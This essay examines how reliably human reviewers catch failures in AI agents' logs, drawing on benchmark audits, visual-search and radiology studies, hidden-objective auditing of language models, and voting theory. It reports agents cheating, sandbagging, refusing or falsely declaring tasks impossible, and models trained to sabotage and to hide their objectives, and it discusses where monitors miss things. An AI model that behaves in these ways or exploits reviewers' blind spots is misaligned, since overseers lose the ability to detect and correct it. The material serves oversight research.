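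Sometimes the task itself is faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examined TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks using runs by 13 models. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse, an example of sampling by suspicion. Two language models then applied a rubric to the failed runs, and people checked every task.

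The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. Nine had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. The researchers also measured how often an agent would succeed five times out of five, which averaged 20.8% across all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones.

A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks by hand, so this is one of the few cases where two human reviews of agent tasks can be compared. Amazon's reviewers flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also among the 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Together they flagged 29 tasks, including four that only Amazon's team flagged and five that only the other team flagged. Some of these may be false alarms, since neither list is definitive.

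The language models flagged more tasks, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers confirmed 23 of the 35 and 24 of the 33. The models seem to have missed very little, but the reviewers checked after the models had flagged tasks, and the flags may have influenced them.

An agent can also fail because it won't try. In UK AISI's study, besides the agent that refused in 10% of its attempts, another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they stated in some form that the task was impossible with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one in every turn. An evaluator who reads these failures as a lack of hacking skill will underestimate what the models could do for someone who got round the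 refusals.

### Open reading and fixed categories

These audits differ in whether the reviewers knew beforehand what kind of failure they were looking for.

| Audit | Logs | Readers | Agreement between people | Origin of the failure types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | 2,184 | GPT-5; people checked 116 flagged runs | Not given | Six categories chosen in advance |
| *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list of threats | Hundreds | The researchers | Not given | Open reading, then grouping |
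| The same paper, airline tasks | Runs by 13 models on 50 tasks | Two language models, then people | 41 of 50 tasks, with Amazon's team | Three sources of error, refined by reading |
| *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* | 468 failed runs | People | Not given | A list of 16 categories |
| UK AISI | 6,390 | UK AISI staff | Not given | General description of the logs, then narrower categories |
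| CAISI | Not given | CAISI staff with AI tools | Not given | Cheating, chosen in advance |

The most open-ended of these produced the list of threats in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The researchers read hundreds of logs closely, collected whatever looked wrong, and sorted it into 15 kinds of threat to a benchmark's credibility. Seven of them, such as agents looking up answers, agents deliberately underperforming, or an environment that lacks a necessary tool, make the score a poor measure of ability. Five make ability on the benchmark a poor guide to usefulness outside it. For example, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that pass one popular benchmark.

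These 12 threats fitted two ideas that social scientists had used since the 1960s to judge experiments. The other three (costly actions, broken constraints and dangerous reasoning) did not, and all occurred in runs where the agent might well have achieved its goal. An audit based only on those two ideas might have had no category for them.

The researchers then compared their list with reports from organisations that test AI models, including UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research, and treated these reports as independent confirmation. However, three of the paper's 11 authors worked at UK AISI and another worked at Apollo Research. This weakens the confirmation, because people who share methods and colleagues may notice the same things.

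It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether reviewers started with a list of failure categories or built one from the logs. In the WebArena-Lite audit, the reviewers sorted the 102 failed runs of the best set-up into 16 categories. In the largest category, with 32 runs, the agent scrolled up and down a page without learning anything new. Only one run went into the category for other errors. The paper doesn't say whether the reviewers wrote the list before the review or built it from the same runs. Having only one run left over would be impressive in the first case but unremarkable in the second.

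## How many failures do reviewers find when the failures are known in advance?

The researchers who audited agents' logs could not count the failures they missed, but experimenters who plant the failures themselves can. These experimenters usually also make sure that every participant sees the material containing the failure, so their results measure only how often people recognize a failure they are shown. A real review will find a smaller share, because reviewers may never look at the material that contains the failure.

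### Security holes in a web application

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known security holes. The developers knew they were looking for security holes, but none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't reliably better at finding them.

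Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they reported things. A developer who flags every suspicious line will catch more holes than a cautious colleague with the same knowledge, but will also raise more false alarms.

### Rare failures

People also report a target less readily when they expect it to be rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images made of overlapping, see-through photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image contained none.

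Psychologists separate people's ability to tell targets from other items from their willingness to report a target. They calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of targets that people find, and the false alarm rate F, the share of empty images that people wrongly flag:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling targets from non-targets. A higher criterion, c, means they need more evidence before they report a target. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but auditors use that word for H.

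Suppose the people looking for tools wrongly flagged 5% of the empty images when tools were common. With their hit rate of 93%, their d′ would be 3.1 and their criterion 0.1. If d′ stayed the same when the hit rate fell to 70%, their criterion would have risen to 1.0 and their false alarm rate would have fallen to about 0.5%.

Transcript reviewers can also trade missed failures against false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain failures, a reviewer with the lower criterion would find 93 of them and raise 495 false alarms, while one with the higher criterion would find 70 and raise about 47. Both understand the transcripts equally well, but a manager who complains about false alarms will push them towards the higher criterion.

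*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target. Rarity raised their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. The true average may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The analysis also lacks more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because usable data couldn't be obtained for them.

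A higher criterion may not fully explain the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to report failures more readily would help little, and shorter sessions might help more. Some laboratory misses are also slips of the hand, made because people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. They can catch these mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. A reviewer writing a verdict on a long transcript is less likely to make this kind of slip.

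The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists read the same mammograms in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work and 12% in a session where cancer was common. The researchers had picked the cases for the experiment, so 30% isn't the clinic's usual miss rate. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimates that rarity could account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

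A particular type of failure can be rare even when failures overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, while any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer.

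Agent logs may have the same structure. If an agent fails in 5% of its runs, its reviewers will not think of failure as rare. But if those failures are split evenly among 50 types, each type occurs in only one in 1,000 runs. The figures from the game may exaggerate the danger, since players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, but reviewers of logs would have little practice with their rarest failures too.

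### Failures that nobody mentioned

In all of these experiments, people knew what they were looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested what happens when they don't. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

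The same radiologists found about 55% of the nodules, which were far smaller than the gorilla. People without medical training found about 12%, and none of the 25 saw the gorilla. Expertise therefore helped a great deal in finding the nodules, which both groups were looking for. It may also have helped a little in noticing the unexpected gorilla, but the difference between four of 24 radiologists and none of 25 untrained people is too small to be sure.

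The eye-tracking result is the most difficult one for an auditor to deal with. A company can record that a reviewer opened a transcript and scrolled to the end, and could even record where the reviewer looked, but these records wouldn't show that the reviewer noticed what was there.

Radiologists might reasonably ignore a gorilla because it is medically irrelevant, so other experimenters have used findings that matter to the patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology papers, whose unexpected objects include a large breast mass. Radiologists searching for lung nodules often missed the mass too.

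Reviewers also decide for themselves what to look for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on software where security mattered. When the researchers asked what they focused on during code review, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought up security, 111 claimed that they always considered it. Some may have given the answer that sounded right, but others may just need a reminder to consider security.

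In another code-review experiment, developers read code that did not check its input properly, which is a common security hole. Many of those who missed the hole found it after the experimenters warned them it was there, so they had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. Another 60 participants still couldn't find it, probably because they lacked that knowledge.

This test is easy to repeat with real logs. When the company discovers a failure that its reviewers missed, it can give the same transcript to colleagues who haven't heard about the failure, tell them what kind of failure it contains, and see whether they can find it.

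### Shortcuts inside a model

Warning of a fault is harder when nobody knows what the fault might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem in programs that classify images. A spurious correlation is an accidental link between a feature and the right answer. For example, if the X-rays of children in a training set all carry one hospital's tag, a program may learn to identify children by the tag instead of the bones. It will then look accurate until it is given an adult's X-ray with the same tag.

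The researchers built such faults by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge a program that identifies dog breeds. Some saw only the program's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer. TCAV measures how much the answer depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected the answer. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious features.

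Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the program, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

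Only participants who had TCAV and had received the warning rejected the faulty model. TCAV can test for stripes only if somebody thinks of stripes, so it depends on the user's suspicions, as the table shows. The warning alone did not help. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4 and the sound one a 3.

Among people who were not warned, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influence functions also gave the sound model a 3. The warning also lowered the sound model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had TCAV or no explanation.

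Highlighted images can also make a sound model look faulty. The researchers compared the highlighting with an ideal picture in which only the tag lit up, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, faulty models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on tagged images. A reviewer who saw the tag light up therefore couldn't safely conclude that the model relied on it.

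*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Its method measures how well explanations distinguish models that rely on such a correlation from models that don't. This can establish that the explanations contain the evidence, but a person may still fail to notice it, as radiologists did with the gorilla in their scans.

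### Objectives hidden in language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers a task between these two extremes. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate the model for worrying behaviour. The teams were looking for a problem but did not know which one.

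Three of the four teams identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference. If access was irrelevant and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Such experiments are also hard to enlarge. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, that they differ in skill, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for solid statistics. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one other experiment that suggests access matters, in which auditors who saw only inputs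 and outputs couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Their own experiment used an AI investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, to avoid the shortage of human investigators. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

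The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of texts and collected the target model's continuations. Tools for examining the model's internals were less successful than this one. The model's training data, which none of the tools gave the investigator, may have helped the three successful teams more than their view of the model's internals. That could explain why the result of the four teams seems to conflict with this one.

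How the researchers had planted a behaviour also affected how often the investigator found it. For the same 14 behaviours, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on average across the tools when the researchers had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour and used a milder form of training against confession. The average was 22.2% when they had trained it on examples of the behaviour and used a stronger form of training against confession. A detection rate from one planted failure may therefore depend as much on the planting method as on the reviewer.

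One of the tools resembles review after the fact. It gave the investigator 50 finished conversations with the target model, which another program had selected as the most worrying, along with summaries. This lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. The investigator became much better at detecting a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, finding it in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17, but worse at detecting a model that withheld information to protect animals, finding it in 37 attempts instead of 60. After reading the summaries, it asked the model only about a third as many questions, and half the time it used them to follow up ideas from the summaries.

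The investigator sometimes missed a behaviour even when the evidence described it directly. In one case, the summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator took this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, since checking one against the evidence is easy.

People who review an agent's logs usually have less to work with than the team that failed, because unlike that team, they can't ask the model a new question when something looks odd. They can only read answers to questions that somebody else asked, perhaps months earlier and for a different purpose.

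### Code that carries an AI label

Few experiments so far have had people review the work of AI systems. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study whether developers read code differently when they believe a language model wrote it. The researchers inserted faults into code that people had written before October 2021, when today's coding assistants were not yet in use. They labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and showed other participants the same passages without the label. Developers spent more time on the code when it carried the label, but did not scrutinise it differently.

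Both groups read identical code, so this design isolates the effect of the label. For the same reason, it can't show whether people recognise the mistakes that language models actually make. Those mistakes may look different from human ones, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often had to judge code in languages they barely knew.

Suggestions about where to look also shift developers' attention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an automatically generated review concentrated on the places it had flagged, and found no more of the serious problems than those who worked without one.

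### Expected and unexpected failures compared

Ranking these experiments by detection rate would be misleading, because finding a security hole in a web application is a different task from finding a shadow on a lung. Comparisons are useful within a single experiment that tests the same reviewers or the same material under two conditions.

People who knew what to look for found most of it, even when it was rare. As targets became rarer, the share they missed rose from 7% to 30% for the tools and from 12% to 30% for the cancers. By contrast, 83% of the radiologists looking for nodules missed a large object they had no reason to expect. In the dog-breed experiment, people who had not been warned never clearly rejected a faulty model, whichever explanation they were given.

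Rare but familiar failures and unexpected failures also have different remedies. A second look may be enough to catch the first kind. A warning can lead reviewers to expect the second kind, but the person giving the warning must already know about the failure.

### From experiments to real logs

Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies overstate how much rarity affects many real searches. Experimenters often tell participants after every image whether they were right, and this feedback increased the shift in criterion by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was the right answer, so people become even more reluctant to report a target. Log reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so their criterion may shift less.

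Agent failures can be much rarer than the targets in these experiments, which mostly appeared in 2–5% of images. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew as the gap between common and rare targets widened, but few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time.

Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people without feedback gradually widened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who judges borderline cases without feedback may likewise start to count milder cheating as clear cases become rarer. The reported rate could then stay level while the agent's behaviour improved. This widening has rarely appeared in visual search, where people look for a definite object, so it is more likely to affect a question such as "was this misleading?" than "did the agent delete a file?"

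In the mammography experiment, radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the session where cancer was common, and 70% of the same cancers in ordinary work. A company that tests its log reviewers on a batch full of planted failures may similarly overestimate how many they will find in daily work, where failures are rare. If they find 88% in the test, the company may expect them to miss 12 failures in every 100, when they might miss 30. Scattering a few planted failures among the ordinary records would give a more realistic figure, but collecting enough results would take much longer.

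Companies can also use batches of planted failures to keep reviewers alert. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed, but also led to more false alarms. In another mammography task, people who received exaggerated feedback about their misses became too ready to report cancer.

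Most of this evidence comes from images, which people can grasp within seconds. A transcript may take hours to read, so a reviewer's attention has more time to wander. But a reviewer can search a transcript for a word, which a radiologist can't do with a scan. Searching helps mainly with expected failures, because the reviewer has to choose the word.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) describe a test that is closer to reading logs. They asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, after inserting into one of them either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. An auditor could do the same with a transcript by inserting an entry that makes no sense for the task and asking the reviewers afterwards whether they had noticed anything odd.

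Experiments should also include records with no failures, because otherwise a reviewer who flags every record gets a perfect score. In a recent test of its own auditing, Anthropic gave a human auditor, who worked with an automated helper, three models it had trained to sabotage the company and two ordinary ones. The sabotaging models were fairly easy to detect in one respect, because Anthropic hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing.

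Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones for two other reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each hidden behaviour into a model directly, and that this narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training. Reviewers also learn what their employer tends to plant. If a company always plants deleted backups, its reviewers will start looking for them, and their score will no longer reliably predict how well they would find a failure that nobody at the company has thought of.

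## When do more reviewers find more failures, and when do they not?

If reviewers miss too many failures, a company can have more people read each record. How much this helps depends on whether the new reviewers miss the same failures as the old ones.

Suppose a reviewer who reads the record of a failure recognises it with probability p, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If reviewers miss failures independently, one reviewer's miss gives no information about whether another will miss the same failure. The chance that two reviewers both miss it is then (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n reviewers miss it is (1 − p)^n. Otherwise at least one of them finds it:

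P(at least one of n reviewers finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

### The same average with two different results

In two hypothetical companies, each reviewer finds 30% of failures on average. In company A, all failures are equally hard to find, so the probability p that a reviewer finds a given failure is always 0.3. In company B, p is 0.6 for half of the failures and 0 for the other half, which no reviewer has the knowledge to recognise.

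| Reviewers | Company A finds | Company B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Company B can't find more than 50% of failures, however many reviewers it hires. A failure that one reviewer misses is probably one that none of them can recognise, so a second reviewer finds it only 17% of the time instead of 30%.

Smaller differences in difficulty also make extra reviewers less useful. For a given average p, they help most when every failure is equally hard, because otherwise they spend much of their effort finding the easy failures again. If p were 0.01 instead of 0 for company B's hard failures, the company would need 69 reviewers for a 50% chance of finding any particular one.

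The overlap between reviewers' findings can help a manager tell whether their company is more like A or B. Out of 100 failures, we would expect two reviewers to have nine findings in common in company A and 18 in company B. Auditors also use this overlap to estimate how many failures remain undetected, a method called capture–recapture.

An average detection rate of about 30% is realistic in at least one field. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to studies of 11 user interfaces, in which researchers either watched people use the software or asked evaluators to look for flaws. The rate averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The formula fitted well over the first 15 or so people. In the study with the lowest rate, 15 users of an office system ran into 145 problems, and 76 of them were each found by only one user,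 so the system probably had more problems that nobody had found.

### The cost in false alarms

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain failures, and each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 sound ones. A company with five reviewers can investigate every record that any reviewer flags, or only those that several flag.

| The company investigates a record if | Failures found in company A | Failures found in company B | False alarms |
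|---|---|---|---|
| its only reviewer flags it | 30 | 30 | 198 |
| any of five reviewers flags it | 83 | 49 | 951 |
| at least two of five flag it | 47 | 46 | 38 |
| at least three of five flag it | 16 | 34 | 1 |

In company B, requiring two flags instead of one loses very few failures and removes almost all the false alarms. In company A, it loses more than a third of the failures.

These figures also assume that reviewers raise false alarms independently. If a harmless command looks dangerous to everyone with the same training, all five reviewers will flag it, and no voting rule will remove the false alarm.

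### When a majority vote helps

A majority vote in company A finds only 16 failures, about half as many as a single reviewer. The Condorcet jury theorem explains why. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) states the theorem for jurors who vote independently and are each right with the same probability, which must be above one half whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

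For five jurors who are each right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is:

P(majority is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

Jurors must do better than chance on both sound and failed records, which is easy to overlook when failures are rare. A reviewer in company A is right on 97% of all records, because most records are sound and the reviewer seldom flags those, but is right on only 30% of the records that contain failures. A manager who relied on the 97% would expect a vote to help, but the vote would miss most of the failures that individual reviewers had found.

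Larger groups can also do worse when records vary in difficulty. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on half of the records and 40% of the time on the rest. One reviewer is right 65% of the time overall, a majority of three 66.2%, and a majority of five 65.4%. A very large group would be right only half the time, because it would get every easy record right and every hard one wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions theorems in which the best group size is also finite and possibly small. *Jury theorems*, a separate survey, concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications.

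### Reviewers who share one log

In Condorcet's theorem, each juror's vote is a separate signal about the truth, as if each had seen the crime from a different place. Dietrich and List argue that real jurors usually see the same evidence, so their votes are independent only given that evidence. If wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, the hair may mislead the whole jury.

In their model, therefore, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal interpretation of the evidence, meaning the verdict the best possible observer would reach. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that interpretation, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

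Suppose a log would lead an ideal reader to the right verdict 90% of the time, and each reviewer agrees with the ideal reader 70% of the time. One reviewer is right 66% of the time and a majority of five is right 77% of the time, but no majority, however large, is right more than 90% of the time. The refund agent's log without tool results would mislead even an ideal reader, so additional reviewers would only make the shop more confident that every customer had received a refund.

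Even a unanimous vote may leave considerable doubt. Suppose one record in 100 contains a failure, and an ideal reader would flag 90% of those records but also 5% of the records of sound runs. If a million reviewers all flag the same record, the chance that it contains a failure is still only about 15%, because there are more misleading records of sound runs than correctly flagged failures.

Adding reviewers can make errors more likely if they all had the same training. Dietrich and List assume that each juror will probably interpret any given evidence correctly, but reviewers who learned from the same manual may not do so for every failure. If the manual leaves out a command that switches off backups, most of them may read the command as harmless. A majority vote will then be more likely to be wrong than a single reviewer, even though the log contains all the necessary evidence.

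Courts generally forbid jurors to gather their own evidence, but a company can let its reviewers do so. One reviewer could read the agent's log while another checks the bank statement, which would give the company a second source of evidence that it wouldn't have if both read the log.

### Do people working separately make different mistakes?

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority determines the output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

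*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

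Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. Programs from the two universities often failed together, so sharing a university didn't explain the result.

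About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson describe four as examples. The two that programmers didn't share were slips, such as typing the wrong variable. The two shared ones came from misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at the limited precision the program used. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Four examples can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that independent work removes slips more readily than misunderstandings.

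Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment hadn't followed a proper development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which only one of the 82 faults found before the final tests appeared as an identical pair.

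In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They argued that the other study had less room for diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. On the number of tests, they said their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They also reported that a NASA-led group had confirmed their result with 20 programs written at four universities. That group, whose study was *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, included John Kelly, one of the critics.

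Voting still reduced failures, even though the programs shared some of them. An average program in the original experiment failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson therefore objected to engineers relying on the predicted reliability, not to every use of the method. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very high reliability such software needs.

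Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 models working in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

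Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and good programs can easily outvote it, so this reduction may overstate the gain from diversity. About two thirds of the groups never failed, while the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two of their members made the geometry mistake.

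These experiments are only indirect evidence about reviewers, because writing a program isn't the same as reviewing a log. But a reviewer who believed the two circles were the same would have trouble recognising the fault. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind shared failures. They suggest people who write tests may make the same mistakes as the programmers.

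### Testing a team for blind spots

A company can test whether its reviewers all miss the same types of failure by adding someone with different knowledge or access and checking whether that person finds new types. Suppose a team of three has found 40 failures of six types in a batch of transcripts. The company gives the whole batch to a payments engineer and to another reviewer with the same background as the team, without telling either what the team found.

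The reviewer finds six more failures, all of known types. The team must have missed these through slips, and more readers of the same kind would probably catch more of them. The engineer finds only three, but two are payments in the wrong currency, a type that nobody on the team has reported. The engineer's findings are more worrying because they suggest that the team can't recognise a whole class of failures.

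Two people may use different names for the same type of failure, so someone who doesn't know who found each failure should sort them into types. A second reading after a warning, as in the code-review experiment, would show whether the original reviewers lacked the knowledge. If the engineer finds no new types, the result is less informative, because the engineer may lack the same knowledge.

In Nielsen and Landauer's data, three groups examined a telephone banking system with 16 known usability problems. On average, a single non-specialist found 22% of the problems, a single usability specialist found 41%, and a single "double specialist", who also knew this type of system, found 60%.

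The fitted curve for the non-specialists levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists level off at 16. On these curves, five non-specialists together would find about eight problems, fewer than one double specialist would find alone. The limit of 12 is an estimate, and the model tends to slightly underestimate the total, so a large group of non-specialists might find a few more.

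### Discussion, specialisation and rotation

Discussion helps most with failures that are hard to notice but easy to confirm. In company A, a majority vote finds 16% of the failures. If reviewers read separately and then show each other what they flagged, the group could find up to 83%, provided the others recognise a real failure once somebody points to it. The group could also reject many false alarms.

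Reviewers should write down their verdicts before they talk, because a confident colleague may sway the group. Disagreements are common, even among physicians who judge the same hospital records. The group can use them as a list of cases to discuss, but discussion can't help with a failure that nobody has flagged.

Specialists are more useful when the team lacks knowledge. Suppose company B replaces one of its five reviewers with a specialist who finds each failure in the hard half with probability 0.6 but none of the others. Working alone, this specialist would also find only 30% of all failures, but the team would find 79% instead of 49%. With two specialists and three of the original reviewers, it would find 89%. Adding a sixth reviewer of the original kind instead would have raised the team's share by only about 0.3 percentage points.

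Reviewers with access to different information can have the same effect as reviewers with different knowledge. CoMSES's *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* simulates juries whose subgroups hold different information. Representing the subgroups equally can make a correct verdict more likely, and if one subgroup has especially strong evidence, the jury may need members of that subgroup to reach a correct verdict.

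Reviewers may also become too familiar with a system or too close to the people who run it, a problem that rotation addresses. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories, described in Toffel (2015), *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says this finding supports rotating auditors. It also says audits were more lenient where there were financial conflicts of interest.

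Fewer reported violations can also mean that a factory has improved since the last visit, so a company that rotates its log reviewers should use planted failures to check whether rotation helps. Rotation also means that new reviewers have to learn how the system works. In the factory audits, less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so a company would do better to swap experienced reviewers between systems than to replace them with beginners.

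## What does the review of hospital records show about adding reviewers?

The formulas for combining reviewers depend on how often each reviewer is right and how often reviewers miss the same failures. Most audits of AI agents' logs report neither figure. Hospitals are the best place to look for such figures, because medical researchers have been re-reading patients' records for more than 30 years and have often measured how well the readers agree. In *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guideline on reporting such studies, Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) still call record review the gold standard. The reviewers mostly judge the work of doctors and nurses, so the results apply only partly to automated systems.

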